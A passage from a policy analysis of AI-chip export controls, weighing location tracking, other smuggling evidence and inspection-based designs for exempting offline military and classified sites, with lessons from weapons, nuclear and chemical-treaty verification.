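In the last row, the unregistered chips all belong to honest owners who haven't done the paperwork, and every diverted chip is on the approved list. Investigators who concentrated on the unregistered chips would find no smuggling. An unchecked register could therefore be worse than none, because it would steer investigators away from the diverted chips.

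Inspections make a false entry risky. At a site that has no real chips, the first proper test of a randomly chosen chip would expose the lie, so the smuggler's risk of being caught depends mostly on how often inspectors come. If they visit a random fifth of registered sites each year, a fake site has a 20% chance of a visit in its first year and a 49% chance within three years. If they visit half, the chances are 50% and 88%. Inspectors have to test the hardware as well as count it, because replicas could pass a count.

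The CAIS Action Fund presents the Chip Security Act's on-site audits as protection for offline data centres. The audits would also keep the register useful, provided auditors actually visit the sites.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on a reply

American investigators found smuggling rings before any law required tracking pings. Feldgoise told Tavenner that BIS uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and checks on foreign buyers. Taking chips offline doesn't directly affect any of these.

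Sales records can reveal a suspicious buyer before a chip leaves the factory, without any location check. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes Megaspeed, which became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singaporean company. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Yet it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips.

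But the records are scattered among many companies. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from Nvidia's other customers. *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States, some of which leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership. This would help even if the chips never answered a ping, because a regulator could see who was supposed to have them.

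Trade statistics can reveal smuggling on a larger scale. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. If the whole $3.2 billion gap were eight-chip AI servers at $400,000 each, it would represent 64,000 chips.

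Such gaps don't always indicate smuggling, because countries record trade differently. Nanos and colleagues explain that China lists the country where goods were made, while Taiwan lists the country it ships them to. They consider the price better evidence, since servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade data average $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs. BIS can use these statistics to decide which trade route to examine, but not to identify a buyer.

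Power use is a good test of a buyer's story. The servers in the Super Micro case reportedly went to a Bangkok company called OBON. Grunewald calculates that they would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts in total. BIS could have asked where OBON planned to run them.

The same test works on a site whose owner says it is offline, because an air gap doesn't reduce the electricity bill. A cluster of 2,000 chips would draw 3 to 4 megawatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity would cost about $2.6 million to $3.5 million. A registered site with no such bill probably doesn't have the chips, or at least isn't using them. The owner could forge a bill, but the electricity company has its own records. American investigators would have no easy way to get those records for a hidden cluster in China.

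Satellite images can show whether a building looks like a data centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that images at 50-centimetre resolution can show substations, cooling equipment and rows of backup generators. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. If the owner had registered that building as a working AI cluster, the images would be a useful warning.

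Satellites are much better at exposing false offline claims than at finding hidden clusters. China has many lawful data centres, and images can't show which chips are inside, so a hall of smuggled Nvidia chips may look the same from above as a hall of Chinese ones. The study focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, since smaller ones may be in ordinary buildings with no clear visual signs. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, 50 megawatts is enough for 25,000 to 33,000 chips, so all 20,000 diverted chips in the example could run at one site below that size.

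Asking the manufacturer for a repair can expose a hidden chip, because Nvidia could compare its serial number with a list of chips that had stopped responding. A careful smuggler would never ask, but later owners might, because they may not know the chip's history, especially if they bought it from a dealer.

**Informants** may be the most useful source on a hidden cluster, because brokers, shippers, technicians and accountants each know something about it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) supports a separate Senate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected. These rewards should work best on people outside China. Someone inside the country might fear punishment for helping American investigators, and the US government may not be able to collect a fine from a Chinese company.

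Investigators can also **follow a shipment**. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) describes a Reuters report that US authorities hid tracking devices in selected shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers, mostly in the packaging but sometimes inside the servers. These trackers work during shipping, when a ping can't. But they suit shipments that investigators already suspect, and putting one in every box would be much more work.

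### Does tracking still deter smugglers?

CSET and the Chip Security Act's supporters both expect location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they differ on how much this is worth. CSET considers the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that limit their value and have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the extra costs could deter some smuggling, but that the amount is "unknowable".

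The Foundation for American Innovation is more confident about pings, calling them a powerful, low-cost deterrent, particularly for large data centres, whose operators would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This is a good argument about fake replies, but an operator who withholds replies doesn't have to fake anything. Large clusters are at a disadvantage then only if someone investigates the missing replies, since a buyer would find it harder to explain thousands of unresponsive chips than ten.

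Supporters have a better argument in early warning, which AI Frontiers says would help BIS direct its limited resources. Suppose a front company buys 2,000 chips every three months and sends them all to China. If nobody stops it for two years, it gets eight batches, or 16,000 chips. Two years is realistic, since Nvidia audited Megaspeed about two years after certifying it. If BIS stopped sales within five months because the first batch was silent, the front company would get only two batches, or 4,000 chips.

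A false offline registration would give the front company more time. If no inspector came for a year, it would get four batches, twice as many as without the registration. The people behind it could also set up another company after BIS caught the first. Tracking would still force them to do so more often, and each new company would need money, a supplier and a believable reason to buy AI chips.

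Tracking would do little about the chips already in China. The foundation suggests that Nvidia could add location checks to exported GPUs through a firmware update, but smugglers have no reason to install it. Most of the roughly 466,000 chips smuggled by the end of 2025 would therefore remain untracked, and tracking would mainly deter the smuggling of chips sold in the future.

Some critics doubt that Congress has weighed these limits. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that attaching the Act to the defence bill has restricted debate. The complaint is fair, because the Act's effect depends so much on details such as who notices when a chip stops replying. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it changes hands. Without one, a seller might assume that the new owner was answering the pings,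 and nobody would notice that the chip had stopped replying.

Someone also has to act on the warning, and Transformer describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. The work may still be manageable if investigators look at buyers instead of individual chips. In a press report that Epoch AI cites, a dealer said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. If each buyer had ordered 250 of the 22,450 unregistered silent chips in the example, there would be about 90 buyers to check. Visiting each one once would take about 6% of the roughly 1,500 checks BIS carries out abroad each year.

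## How could a rule exempt military and classified sites without opening a loophole?

A rule could excuse offline sites from pings but still require someone to count their chips. Governments have faced this problem with exported missiles, submarine fuel and chemical plants, and each time they kept some check on the secret sites. For AI chips, the best design is probably a register of offline sites, backed by inspections, with stricter terms where smuggling is common. Exempting military users outright would be simpler but much easier to abuse.

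### How the Pentagon counts weapons it has sold

Golden Sentry is the Pentagon's programme for checking that foreign governments store and use American weapons as they promised. A 1996 law requires regular visits to those governments' installations, according to Federal Times' *Unknowns about Ukraine gear accountability revealed in watchdog report* (2024). For sensitive items, such as Stinger missiles and night-vision devices, officials also check every serial number and the security of the storage site.

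The Pentagon inspector general's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) gives the deadlines for counting items. The first count is due within 90 days of an item's entry in the Pentagon's database, and each later count is due within a year of the last one. A recipient government also needs the State Department's written consent before it passes an item on or disposes of it.

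A Stinger missile costs about $49,000, almost the same as the $50,000 assumed earlier for an AI chip. The size of a missile stockpile is also a military secret, but governments let Americans count the missiles because that is a condition of getting them. This weakens a ministry's case for refusing a chip count to hide its computing power. Chips do hold secret data and missiles mostly don't, but an inspector can check a chip's identity without seeing what it computes. Golden Sentry covers transfers between governments, whereas companies sell most AI chips commercially, so BIS would have to make allowing counts a condition in its export rules or licences.

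The war in Ukraine tested the programme. The American embassy in Kyiv closed in February 2022, and for months there were too few American staff to count anything. By June 2023, counts were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion worth of sensitive equipment, or 59%, according to DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024). A year later only 12% of the items were overdue, although the total value had grown to $2.61 billion. That sum would buy about 52,000 AI chips, more than the highest earlier estimate for all the allied governments' offline chips. If officials can keep most of their counts up to date in a country at war, they should be able to do so at a data centre in a peaceful allied country such as France.

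Much of the improvement came from letting Ukraine's forces count the weapons themselves, partly with bar-code scanners, and report every three months. American staff compared the reports with their database and found many mistakes. In one case, Ukraine had listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or used up, then reported that it still had them.

A weapon can be overdue for a count without having been stolen. Task & Purpose points out that the inspector general's January 2024 report didn't examine diversion. The later evaluation suggests that Ukrainian soldiers had fired many of the uncounted missiles in 2022, before anyone recorded their serial numbers. But without those records, inspectors can't tell whether a missile was fired or sold, and they would have the same trouble telling whether a missing chip was stolen or destroyed if nobody recorded its destruction.

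Weapons that reached Ukraine from other countries were the hardest to track. DoD OIG found no inventory data for 30% of them, because the State Department and the Pentagon had no agreement to tell the offices doing the inventories about approved transfers. An exempt chip could also go missing from the records if one ally gave it to another. An exemption should therefore cover specific chips at a specific site and end for any chip that leaves.

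### The submarine clause in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons to make sure none of it goes into bombs. Submarine reactors use nuclear fuel for a military purpose but aren't weapons. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, lets a country withdraw material from inspection for such uses.

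The country must promise not to use the material in weapons, and agree with the agency on when inspections will stop and restart. It must also keep the agency informed of the amount and composition of the uninspected material. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The agency's agreement covers only matters such as timing and reporting, and may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

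Australia plans to use this clause for eight nuclear-powered submarines that it is acquiring with American and British help under a pact called AUKUS. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, calls the clause a loophole. The submarines' fuel will be weapons-grade uranium, and 25 kg of that is enough for one bomb. Rauf expects the Australian, Brazilian and South Korean submarine programmes to put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium beyond the IAEA's inspections. (Brazil's programme uses a lower grade.)

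The AUKUS governments reply that the drafters of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty foresaw submarine reactors. They promise "a robust package of safeguards and verification measures" in *Transfer of the nuclear materials in the context of AUKUS* (Australian Permanent Mission to the UN, Vienna, 2026). The reactors will also arrive sealed, with enough fuel for the submarine's whole life, so the crew will never need to open them, which makes theft harder. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, but Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse such promises.

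The two sides also disagree about who should approve the arrangement. Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026) reports that, at a November 2026 meeting of the IAEA's board, China argued that all member states should decide how the agency monitors South Korea's planned submarines. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate with South Korea directly. In Australia's case, the agency will send the finished arrangement to its board "for appropriate action", which leaves open whether the board can reject it.

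The agency can still check a lot. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) describes a visit to an Australian naval base, a check of the planned shipyard, environmental samples and satellite images. The agency's negotiators want to verify the fuel before the exemption begins. For AI chips, this would mean recording each chip's identity before it enters the classified building and checking it again when it leaves, even if nobody may inspect it in between.

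The talks have been very slow. Australia told the agency about its plans in September 2021, and *Any other business (AUKUS Partners' Update)* (Australian Permanent Mission to the UN, Vienna, 2026) described the talks as ongoing in June 2026. Many AI chips would be close to obsolete after nearly five years, and the Chip Security Act would give Commerce only one year to write its rule. Negotiating separately with every ministry would take too long, so Commerce would need standard terms that a ministry could accept or refuse.

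Other countries will also ask for any exemption the United States accepts from its most trusted ally, and some of them will have worse records. South Korea formally asked to begin talks under the same clause in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). Rauf recalls that South Korea once failed to report experiments in enriching uranium and separating plutonium.

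### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes furthest in letting outsiders into secret sites. Any member can ask for a "challenge" inspection of a site where it suspects a violation. Military bases are not exempt, because the inspection can cover any facility in another member's territory, declared or not, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

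*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, describes how the treaty protects a site's secrets through "managed access". Only specially designated inspectors may take part. Staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can limit chemical tests to showing only whether banned substances are present. If a building is too sensitive to open fully, inspectors may choose a few rooms at random to inspect. In exceptional cases, only one inspector may go in. A country that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way.

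Most of this would suit an AI cluster. Staff could cover the screens and the network cabling, let the inspector choose racks at random, and limit the test to whether each chip is genuine and on the list. The inspector wouldn't learn which model was running.

Chemical companies have accepted routine inspections for decades. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, had completed 3,000 industry inspections by August 2015 (Diplomat Magazine, 2015), or roughly 160 a year since the treaty took effect in 1997. These companies have trade secrets too, so a private AI site can't easily cite its own as a reason to refuse inspection.

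No country is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW still has to keep a team ready and report on its readiness, as it did in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Managed access is a well-designed procedure, but nobody has tried it in a real challenge inspection of a military site whose government had something to hide. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating. Governments may also want to avoid a diplomatic fight, in which case an American right to challenge an ally's data centre might go unused too.

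### Five designs, tried on three sites

The comparison uses three invented sites, with chips priced at $50,000 each. An allied defence ministry has 2,700 chips, worth $135 million, on a classified network. An American cloud company runs an isolated region abroad for an allied government, with 5,000 chips worth $250 million. A private drug maker has 216 chips, worth $10.8 million, in a country that smugglers often use. The verdicts are the author's own, except where a source is cited.

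A **blanket exemption** would excuse a whole category of buyers, such as allied militaries, or every buyer in certain countries. It would create no extra work for the ministry. But suppose a corrupt official ordered 3,000 chips, installed 2,700 and sold the other 300. Those 300 chips would cost the ministry $15 million and might sell for $30 million in China, based on the twofold markup in one case that Epoch AI lists. Nobody outside the ministry would have a reason to look for them.

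The cloud region is harder to classify because a company owns the chips and a government uses them. If the exemption depended on the customer, it should end when the customer leaves, and someone would have to notice the departure. The drug maker wouldn't qualify, but a front company could pose as a supplier to the local armed forces. Exempting whole countries would be worse, because smugglers would set up companies there.

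Under **registration with substitute verification**, the owner lists its offline chips and accepts another check instead of a ping. The ministry could accept a yearly visit by a cleared inspector, using managed access. The cloud company could give BIS its maintenance records and let inspectors in when the customer agreed. The drug maker would get more frequent visits.

A front company could also register, and an unchecked register could steer investigators away from smugglers, as the earlier calculation about silent chips showed. In a high-risk country, BIS could therefore inspect the building before the chips leave the factory. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, the drug maker needs about 320 to 430 kilowatts of power and room for three racks, both of which an inspector could confirm in an afternoon.

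CSET proposes that regulators start with a flexible rule that lets each responsible company choose how to verify location. After a trial period, BIS could require the methods that worked best or keep the rule flexible. This approach would suit offline sites well because inspections of classified AI clusters are new and some early attempts will go badly.

A trusted operator could attest, with penalties for lying, that every chip is still in place. The cloud company could do this because its staff already work in the building and would notice an empty rack. The ministry runs its own machine, so it or another part of its government would have to attest. Nobody suitable could vouch for the drug maker unless it hired an American operator.

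The operator's own employees are the obvious people to abuse an exemption. The allegations in the Super Micro case suggest that an American headquarters doesn't guarantee honesty. CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers for pings, to avoid conflicts of interest. The same reasoning applies to attestations, because a cloud company doesn't want to report its own customer. BIS should test a random sample of the chips covered by each attestation. Ukraine's 421 corrected entries show that even an honest count can contain many errors.

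**A cap on exempt chips.** The IAEA's model agreement has a small exemption of this kind, separate from the submarine clause. A country can exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium in total. Highly enriched uranium counts by its weight times its enrichment, so at 93% the limit is:

1 kg ÷ 0.93 ≈ 1.08 kg

That is about 4% of the 25 kg needed for a bomb, so a country that misused all of it would still have far too little to build one.

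Exempting private buyers who stay under a chip cap would be much less safe, because smugglers can combine small orders. With a cap of 250, the drug maker would escape checks, and so would anyone who set up 80 front companies to buy 20,000 chips. With a cap of eight, the number in one server, buying that many would take 2,500 front companies. That risk might be tolerable, but the exemption would help very few honest sites.

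A cap for each allied government makes more sense. Suppose ten allies could each exempt computing power equal to 5,000 H100s. If all those chips went missing, the loss would be 50,000 H100-equivalents, about 8% of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. The cap has to be set in computing power rather than number of chips, just as the nuclear rule takes enrichment into account. Otherwise a ministry could multiply its exempt capacity by buying newer chips. The cloud region alone might use up its host country's allowance, so attestation would suit it better.

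**Refusal to export.** Finally, the United States could refuse to sell chips to any site it can't check. This would be a fair response to a drug maker that turned away inspectors, but a poor way to treat the ministry, which might buy a rival's chips and leave the United States with no sale and no information. The cloud company could lose its customer for the same reason.

A smuggler could avoid a refusal by promising to stay connected and then going offline after delivery. BIS could stop later sales, but the first batch would be gone. American officials could also abuse this design by threatening to declare an ally's site uncheckable during an unrelated trade dispute. Allies would have good reason to want the grounds for refusal in writing.

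| Design | Allied ministry | US-run cloud abroad | Private plant in a high-risk country | Most likely abuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket exemption | Easy, but missing chips go unnoticed | Unclear whether it qualifies | Excluded, unless it poses as a military supplier | Corrupt officials, front companies |
| Registration with substitute verification | Good, with a cleared inspector | Good | Good, with frequent visits | Front companies, if inspections are rare |
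| Operator attestation | Rests on the government's word | Good, with spot checks | Usually unavailable | The operator's own staff |
| Cap on exempt chips | Limits the possible loss | Probably too small | Too easy to exploit | Smugglers who split their orders |
| Refusal to export | Could push it to a rival supplier | Could cost it the customer | Fair if it refuses inspection | Buyers that disconnect later, American officials |

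Registration works for all three sites, so it should be the basic rule. The cloud company could substitute attestation for some of its inspections, and a ministry that refused all inspectors could get a small, capped allowance. The drug maker would have to accept inspection to get any chips.

The rule could also reward cooperation. Huizenga's amendment calls for recommendations from Commerce on loosening export limits for countries whose chips have security mechanisms. A ministry might accept a yearly count more readily if it made the next delivery faster.

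### Who certifies that a site is classified?

The buyer shouldn't be able to certify its own exemption, since a company that forges a lease can also forge a letter from a defence ministry. BIS could expose a forged letter by asking the government body that approves the country's classified networks to confirm the claim, using contact details it already has. The American embassy could make the request through its defence staff, who usually know their counterparts in the ministry.

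An authentic letter can still be misleading. A bribed official might confirm a site that doesn't exist, or a ministry might label an ordinary office system "classified" to avoid dealing with pings.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether a foreign government's secrets deserve protection. The submarine clause avoids this problem by keeping the agency out of the military activity, and a chip rule could do the same. BIS would only need to know that the site is offline and the chips are there. If "classified" status replaces an automatic ping with an inspector's visit, a ministry gains little by claiming it falsely. But under a blanket exemption, the same false claim would remove all checks.

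Private companies don't need the label. The drug maker's formulas are trade secrets, and inspectors have dealt with those at chemical plants for decades. But a defence contractor that holds classified data could ask its government to confirm the site's status.

### Would the register itself be worth stealing?

A full register would attract foreign spies, as Commerce's proposed record of exported chips would, and someone planning sabotage would value the addresses.

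The nuclear model agreement offers a way to keep sensitive details out of a central database. If a country considers a facility's design particularly sensitive, the IAEA examines the documents on the country's premises and leaves them there, provided they remain available for it to check again.

A chip register could work the same way. BIS would hold the serial numbers, most of which it can already get from exporters, and each ministry would keep its own list of addresses. Before an inspection, BIS would choose serial numbers at random and the ministry would tell a cleared inspector where those chips are. BIS wouldn't need to store any addresses, though the inspector would learn a few.

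The serial numbers could still reveal the size of a military machine if BIS marked 2,700 of them "French military" and someone stole the file. BIS could instead use one label, such as "checked by other means", for every chip that doesn't answer pings, whether it belongs to a ministry or a bank or is a spare in a warehouse. A thief who had only that file couldn't tell which chips were military. The supplier's sales records would still show who bought them, so those need protection too.

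Secrecy could hide a regulator's carelessness or corruption. The Pentagon's inspector general faced a similar problem with weapons in Ukraine. The published report blacks out the number of weapons but gives the share that were overdue for a count, so readers can see whether the programme is improving. An inspector with access to the full chip register could publish the same kind of figure each year, along with the number of inspections that found a problem.

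### How much notice should inspectors give?

Rehman, who wants random or short-notice inspections, points out that nuclear inspectors already make them alongside scheduled ones. Access is slower under the chemical weapons treaty. A country gets at least 12 hours' notice before a challenge inspection team arrives, then has up to 108 hours to let the team into the site, so five days can pass between the notice and entry. In the meantime, the country has to record the vehicles leaving the site so that nobody can remove evidence unnoticed.

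Inspectors would mostly need to watch for chips entering the site, because missing ones could be brought back for the count. A secure site already records deliveries at its gate, so the inspector could ask for that log and search anything that arrived after the site received notice of the inspection.

Five days may not be enough to undo a large theft anyway. Suppose someone has sold 270 of the ministry's 2,700 chips, and an inspector will test 29 at random. The inspector has about a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. If the thief gets half of the sold chips back, the chance is still about 77%. To lower it to about 25%, the thief has to recover 243 of the 270, which may be spread among several buyers in China who have little reason to return them.

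Attestation would also expose any chips borrowed from another site. Five days' notice is a much bigger problem if the inspector only reads stickers, because the operator could use the time to relabel a room full of replicas.

The three sites can therefore have different notice periods. The ministry could get five days, as long as the inspector tests the chips and sees the gate log. At the cloud region, BIS could ask the American staff for a same-day count and send an inspector later. The drug maker has no clearances to arrange, so a day's notice is enough, and some visits could be unannounced.

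The rule also has to deal with sites that keep postponing inspections. The IAEA's model agreement lets a country reject a particular inspector, and the agency then proposes someone else. Repeated refusals go to the agency's board. BIS could likewise let a ministry turn down an inspector or a date once or twice, then withhold new chips and spare parts until a visit took place. The ministry's existing machine would keep running, so a scheduling dispute wouldn't shut down a military system.
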